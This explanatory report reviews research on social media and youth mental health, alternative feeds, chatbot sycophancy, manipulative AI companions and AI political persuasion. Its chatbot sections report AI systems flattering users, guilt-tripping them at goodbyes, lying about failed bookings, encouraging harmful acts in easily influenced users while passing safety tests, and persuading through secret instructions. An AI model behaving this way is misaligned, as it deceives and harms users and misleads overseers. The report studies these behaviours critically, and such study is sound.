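In 2011, 36% of American high school girls said in a government survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year. The share was 57% in 2021 and 53% in 2023. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause, because the rise began soon after teenagers got them.

The timing is weak evidence, since other things changed in those years too, including how willing teenagers were to talk about mental health. Better evidence comes from Facebook's early days, when it opened to one group of colleges after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared student health surveys from colleges that already had Facebook with those from colleges that didn't have it yet. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085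 standard deviations. Students had no control over the date, so the comparison largely avoids the problem that unhappy people may be drawn to social media. But the students were mostly adults. Facebook also had no ranked feed in 2004 and 2005, so any harm it did must have come from something else, such as students comparing themselves with one another.

In a randomised trial in Denmark, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) asked one group of families to hand over their smartphones and limit leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. The children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about 0.5 SD, a large effect. But the trial had only 181 children, everyone knew which group they were in, and it restricted films and games as well as social media.

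Sceptics point out that the correlations are small. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 young people and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, similar to the one they found for eating potatoes. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) reply that the analysis combined boys with girls and social media with television. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations several times as large.

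Even a strong correlation between social media use and poor mental health would leave the direction of causation unclear. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature*, argues that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or in different ways. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, but accepted that some features can harm some young people.

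A small average effect can hide serious harm. If feeds worsened the mental health of 5% of girls by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations. Most researchers would call that tiny, although one girl in twenty would be much worse off. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown that social media caused most of the rise since 2011. But the evidence can't rule out substantial harm to a minority, and studies that report only averages are badly suited to finding it.

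### Do better feeds work?

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to engagement ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. A browser extension changed the feeds of randomly chosen users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The study had 9,386 participants, including a control group. Two of the alternatives promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable outlets, posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

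Together, the five reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The clearest reductions came from adding news and from promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones. Well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not change significantly, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 SD.

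Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. This evidence suggests that companies would lose very little business by switching to a healthier feed, though they often assume otherwise. Users would not gain much either. The extension worked only on computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have a larger effect.

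Li and Gao instead propose giving a post the full boost from likes and reposts only if the model also expects enough replies or quotations, which take more thought. In their simulation of X's ranking, this reduced the exposure of posts linking to unreliable sources without reducing engagement, while changing the weights did not help. But replies are not always thoughtful. The insult in the example above would easily pass this test, because its score came almost entirely from expected replies.

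The best-tested remedy for compulsive use is a time limit that people set for themselves. In *Digital Addiction*, these limits reduced use by 16%, and the reduction lasted for the 12 weeks of the study. They help only people who already want to cut down and who set a limit.

### Lawsuits and regulation

US law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over design features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. In the first half of 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, responsible for damage to the mental health of a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. According to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury decided Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

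The damages came to $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed. The sum is trivial for companies of their size, but the case could influence many later ones. The verdict doesn't resolve the scientific dispute, because a jury decides whether a product harmed one person, and it can be right about that person even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero.

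The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates design directly, with the strictest rules for platforms that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks from their recommender systems, including risks to minors and public health, and offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user. They must also give approved researchers access to internal data, which might eventually let researchers run the checks that X's published code does not allow.

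Offering another feed may not change much by itself. Only 24% of participants in the X experiment were using the newest-first feed when they enrolled, although it was one tap away. If more people switched, the Facebook results suggest they would spend less time scrolling but might see more unreliable posts.

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. This comes closer than any trial to the case that Haidt and the college students had in mind, in which everyone leaves together. But the ban's effects will be hard to measure, because it began nationwide on the same day and left no group of Australian teenagers for comparison.

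## Do chatbots manipulate the people who use them?

Some chatbots do manipulate their users. Several popular AI companions often respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that they have something left to say, which keeps people talking. A more common fault, found in general-purpose chatbots, is taking the user's side too readily. Both behaviors can arise unplanned from training that rewards whatever users like.

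### How training rewards agreement

For preference training, developers usually turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. A standard formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the chance rises as A's lead grows. The chatbot then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

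Suppose a user asks whether it was fine to skip a cousin's wedding. Two answers are equally clear and sensible, but one takes the user's side, and raters choose it 55% of the time. By the formula, it scores 0.2 points higher. The raters' preference is slight, but developers train the chatbot to score well rather than to reproduce the 55–45 split, and the agreeable answer scores higher every time.

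Developers usually restrain this process by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If it used to give the two answers equally often, the odds of the agreeable answer after training are e raised to the power of 0.2 divided by the weight of the penalty:

| Weight of the penalty | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
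| No penalty | 100% |

The network that learned to see too many sad faces exaggerated a slight lean in its labels for a similar reason.

Training favors agreement only when agreeing loses few points on other qualities. If raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, correctness is worth 2.2 points, eleven times as much as agreement. A chatbot trained this way should rarely agree with a user who says that 7 × 8 is 54. But it will often side with the user about the wedding, because raters can't check that answer against anything.

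### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

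Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the checks required for a release measured sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since more flattering models tend to do better. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's own written guidelines for its models, which have a section on avoiding sycophancy.

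### Targeting the users who are easiest to influence

A chatbot trained on feedback from users can learn to treat different users differently, because a conversation can reveal a lot about the user. Training on feedback from paid raters mostly avoids this risk, since the chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot trained on user feedback learns to manipulate users. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave lower ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had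 gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave higher ratings when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of retraining.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users easy to influence. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in those users while giving sensible advice to nearly everyone else. It identified them from how they described themselves at the start, even when they did not say they were gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the retrained model scored about the same as the original.

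The researchers built the vulnerable users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many such people exist or how they would rate a real chatbot. It does show that a chatbot's good behaviour towards 98% of users is weak evidence of how it treats the other 2%. Williams and colleagues also say it was unclear how much of the sycophancy in existing models came from this stage of training, and how much from the human writing they learned from earlier.

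### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

The most prominent study of sycophancy in personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. It tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of prompts. The first was 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and in every post chosen the verdict was that they had. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

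| Prompts | Models that backed the user | People who backed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts | 51% | 0% |
| Harmful or dishonest acts | 47% | Not measured |

The study's best-known finding is that chatbots affirm users "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, but many readers will take it as a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, reported that a model is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user. With a 49% relative increase, models would have affirmed the user in about 58% of requests for advice. They did so in 87%, more than twice the human rate.

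However, the 87% and 39% leave out answers that took no clear stance, which were the majority. The appendix to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the full counts. When all answers are included, the models explicitly backed the user in about 25% of cases on average, and people did so in about 12%. The gap shrinks from 48 points to 13, but the ratio stays at about two to one, so "twice as often as people" is a more reliable summary of the advice results than "49%".

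The Reddit result is harder to interpret. The researchers took the top comment on each post as the verdict and kept only posts where it condemned the poster, which set the human rate of clearing posters at 0%. They also made each model choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared about half the posters, close to the models' average of 51%. The models' rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Qwen's rate does look like leniency, but researchers can't separate leniency from poor judgement without also knowing how often each model condemns people whom the forum cleared.

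*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University published in *Science* in July 2026, makes a broader objection to the human baselines. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's argument that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too. In their response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a neutral outside opinion, and they got similar results when they used paid online workers instead. They accept that nobody knows how close friends would compare. The evidence therefore indicates that chatbots are more agreeable than strangers, but not necessarily more agreeable than friends.

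### What a flattering answer does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, such as announcing a pregnancy at the home of a relative who had just had a miscarriage. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unjustified. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

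| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% (2.0 points) | −28% (1.5 points) |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% (1.5 points) | −21% (1.0 point) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% (1.0 point) | −10% (0.5 points) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The effects of flattery were no weaker when the reply had a machine-like tone or when people were told it came from an AI, even though they trusted it less than when they thought a person had written it.

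These experiments have a serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. The comparison group got an adviser that sided with the other person rather than a neutral one, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The results therefore don't show how consulting a flattering chatbot compares with consulting nobody.

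It is also unclear whether the critical chatbot gave better advice in the live chats. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably done nothing wrong. For example, someone whose sister is angry about not being invited to a small party may not owe her an apology.

A later project by some of the same researchers did use a neutral AI, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that, in a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This does not contradict the *Science* study, because blaming someone else is different from refusing to apologise. But it suggests that flattery is less harmful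 when compared with neutral advice than when compared with criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied longer use by following 1,364 Americans for three weeks. All but a control group discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. People who used a sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD), but they did not spend less time with others.

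Users tend to like the flattering version. In the *Science* experiments, they rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that trains on users' ratings will mostly be following the preferences of people who chose the sycophantic AI.

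### Companions that don't want to say goodbye

AI companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which increase when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving.

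| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user and hinting at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

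De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When it said that it had one more thing to say before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Replies that used restraint kept people for 63 seconds, and pleas not to leave kept them for 42.

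When a chatbot hinted that it had more to say, people stayed out of curiosity, while the other tactics often made them angry enough to reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, though guilt might matter more to someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months than to a paid volunteer who first used it 15 minutes earlier. Many kept replying out of politeness. Of the people who sent another message after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

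An extra 82 seconds is a small harm in itself, and only 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of real chat logs included a goodbye. Whether the effects of such tactics add up over months of daily use matters more, but the experiment was too short to test that.

Users may not punish an app for the curiosity hook, the tactic that works best. When 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges, pleas and attempts to restrain the user made them more likely to say they would quit the app and that its maker deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook raised neither rating, although readers found it more manipulative than an ordinary farewell.

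### Is it manipulation if nobody intended it?

De Freitas and colleagues did not see the companies' instructions or training data, so their audit can't establish that anyone designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. A character who grabs someone's arm may be acting out a scene from romantic fiction. Training that rewards long conversations could also produce clingy replies to a goodbye, even if no developer asked for them.

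Deception doesn't require intent. An orchid that looks like a female bee deceives male bees because the orchids that fooled bees left more offspring. Preference training selects in a similar way, by reinforcing whatever behaviour earned approval. In the therapy experiment, the model's behaviour depended on how easy each user was to influence, which is close to what people mean by manipulation. On another view, manipulation requires someone who wants a result and chooses a dishonest way to get it, so a sycophantic chatbot is only a faulty product.

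Williams and colleagues also had one of their models write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often it proposed deceiving users for their own good. This would be strong evidence of intent if a person wrote it, but it is much weaker evidence from a language model, whose written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer.

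A companion chatbot that falsely claims to exist only for the user puts the same pressure on them whether a marketing team or a training process produced the words. This report defines manipulation by how the influence works, so the claim counts even if nobody intended to manipulate the user. Sycophancy is a less clear case, since a chatbot may agree with someone who is right. It comes closest to manipulation when people mistake flattery for an independent opinion. In the live chats, 7% of participants spontaneously described the AI as objective after talking to the flattering version, about the same as the 8% who did so after talking to the critical one.

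Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame. If a developer learns that its training has produced manipulative behavior and keeps it, the developer can no longer call that behavior an accident. In at least one case, flattery may have been deliberate from the start. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said developers had trained a chatbot to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities.

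### What reduces sycophancy?

Withdrawing the GPT-4o update removed the worst of the problem. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad results as a reason to delay a launch, but its account doesn't include any measure of how well this worked.

Cheng and colleagues tested both a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI released three months after making those promises, so their data provide a rough check of whether it kept them. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, GPT-5 explicitly backed the user in 4% of all its answers, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. On ordinary requests for advice, the rate rose from 19% to 39%. OpenAI may have dealt with the obviously dangerous cases without reducing everyday flattery, although some of the users behind that 39% surely deserved support.

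The researchers ran all these tests between March and August 2025. Developers have since replaced the commercial models, so the rates do not apply to the chatbots people use in late 2026.

A direct instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues got GPT-4o to stop endorsing users by telling it to regard them as in the wrong, but that only replaces automatic agreement with automatic disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions to create a neutral AI, which is a better basis for a remedy. However, most people preferred the flattering AI, which puts the neutral one at a commercial disadvantage.

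Correcting the training has proved harder. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, which at one point made up 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. They also had another language model remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped. In the booking experiment, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

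Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require sycophancy audits before a model's release, because companies have little commercial reason to make a popular product less agreeable. These audits would need to include test users who seem lonely, gullible or in distress, because an audit with only typical users could pass a model that behaves badly towards the few who are easiest to influence.

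## How far can chatbots change political views and actions?

One conversation with a chatbot that argues for a political position can move people's views by about ten points on a 100-point scale, more than skilled human persuaders manage in the same format. Most of that change fades within months. The effect also depends on people discussing politics with a chatbot, which is uncommon outside paid experiments.

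### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with a combined sample of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

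A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers then measured how much several changes to the chatbot added:

| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
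| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The most effective training method used a reward model similar to those in preference training, but it predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind instead of how much a rater would like it. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The study's headline figure for training, a gain of up to 51%, apparently comes from a small open model whose persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9. The training made this model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter.

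The developers' own training made a bigger difference to those models. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

The 27% figure for prompting comes from comparing two instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values did less well. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. This helps explain why training and prompting mattered, since both tended to increase the number of claims.

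Personalisation added little even when the model knew a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. This may be because people state their objections during a conversation, so a chatbot can respond to them without a profile. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues did.

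Telling a chatbot to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models this instruction in an experiment with 12,988 people. It made little difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who supported the position afterwards from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

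### Why were the most persuasive chatbots less accurate?

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training open models for persuasion reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

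The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, chatbots made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A user would therefore see between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

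The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to make many claims probably runs short of well-supported ones, and a reward model that predicts only changes of mind doesn't penalize it for adding poorly supported ones.

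The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may be avoidable. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. A developer could also penalise false claims during training, though one who wanted only to persuade people would have little reason to.

### Elections and candidates

Most people have thought more about whom they want as president than about zoning or bus fares. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

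*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because voters already knew so much about the candidates, especially Trump.

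The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 points when it had to avoid them. Participants gave these answers in a survey straight after the conversation, and nobody checked how they voted.

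The chatbots had instructions to stay factual, yet those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, across countries and models. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge.

These effects should be compared with those of the methods campaigns already use. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues directly compared chatbots with campaign-style videos on one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Chatbots increased support by 20.3 percentage points and the videos by 13.5. However, the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from the longer time people spent with them.

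### Chatbots against human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders and gave the humans favourable conditions. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also tested ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The humans and AI tried to persuade people by text, and the researchers compared the results with those of a non-political chat.

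| Human persuaders | Shift in views, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

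The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The result therefore doesn't show that AI argues better, sentence for sentence. The study also covered only typed conversations between strangers, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than a debating champion.

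More claims are a problem if people can't tell which ones are true. How much participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If a campaign talked to voters in spring, little of the effect would remain by autumn unless it kept talking to them.

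### Do people act differently?

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign a petition, which takes more effort than agreeing with it. They ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A persuasive conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

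The researchers found no relationship between how much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

With so few versions, these correlations are too uncertain to rule out a moderate relationship. All eight strategies in the second experiment also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, making any pattern harder to see. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes but produced the smallest increase in signatures. Combining several techniques, such as planning when to act and asking for small commitments first, produced the largest increase.

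The conversations mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Measuring only opinions would miss this effect on supporters, even though getting supporters to act is a large part of political campaigning.

AI can also raise money. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are small commitments, so these results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could get someone to spend a day campaigning.

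### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot that was openly arguing a case. A company could use its everyday assistant to influence people less openly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball. The episode showed that a widely used assistant can push a political claim at people who never asked about it. The episode alone doesn't establish who was responsible or whether anyone believed the claims, and the insertions were so blatant that users noticed them.

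Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other standard features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

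- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** The assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do this only where the subject came up naturally, in a sentence or two, and at most once per conversation.
- **Open persuasion (632 people).** They used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
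- **Control (1,106 people).** They used the ordinary assistant and finished with a conversation about autumn.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and because conversations about jobs or money offer openings to mention it. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

Hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) in the intended direction, though the margin of error extended just to zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The researchers also counted how many people supported payments of $1,500 a month, as if the payments were a ballot proposal. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which was indistinguishable from no change.

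### Why did so little get through?

The assistant rarely had a chance to persuade people about basic income. The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to every group's home screen. Even so, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group had never encountered basic income by the end, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

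Some simple arithmetic separates the effect of reach from the effect of the message:

average effect = effect on people who have a persuasive conversation × share of people who have one

The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If its passing remarks had worked as well as an open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average effect was 0.034 SD, which implies an effect of about 0.07 SD (0.034 ÷ 0.51) on the people the message reached. Limited exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the message cut it by a further factor of about five.

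People read much less about basic income in the hidden-persuasion conversations, where the sentences mentioning it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Some people had also seen those sentences weeks before the final survey. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more.

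Subtle instructions to a chatbot can shift users' opinions when they are already discussing the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media and secretly told the assistant to take a positive view of it with some of the participants. Those participants' opinions of social media became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

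### What would this mean in an election?

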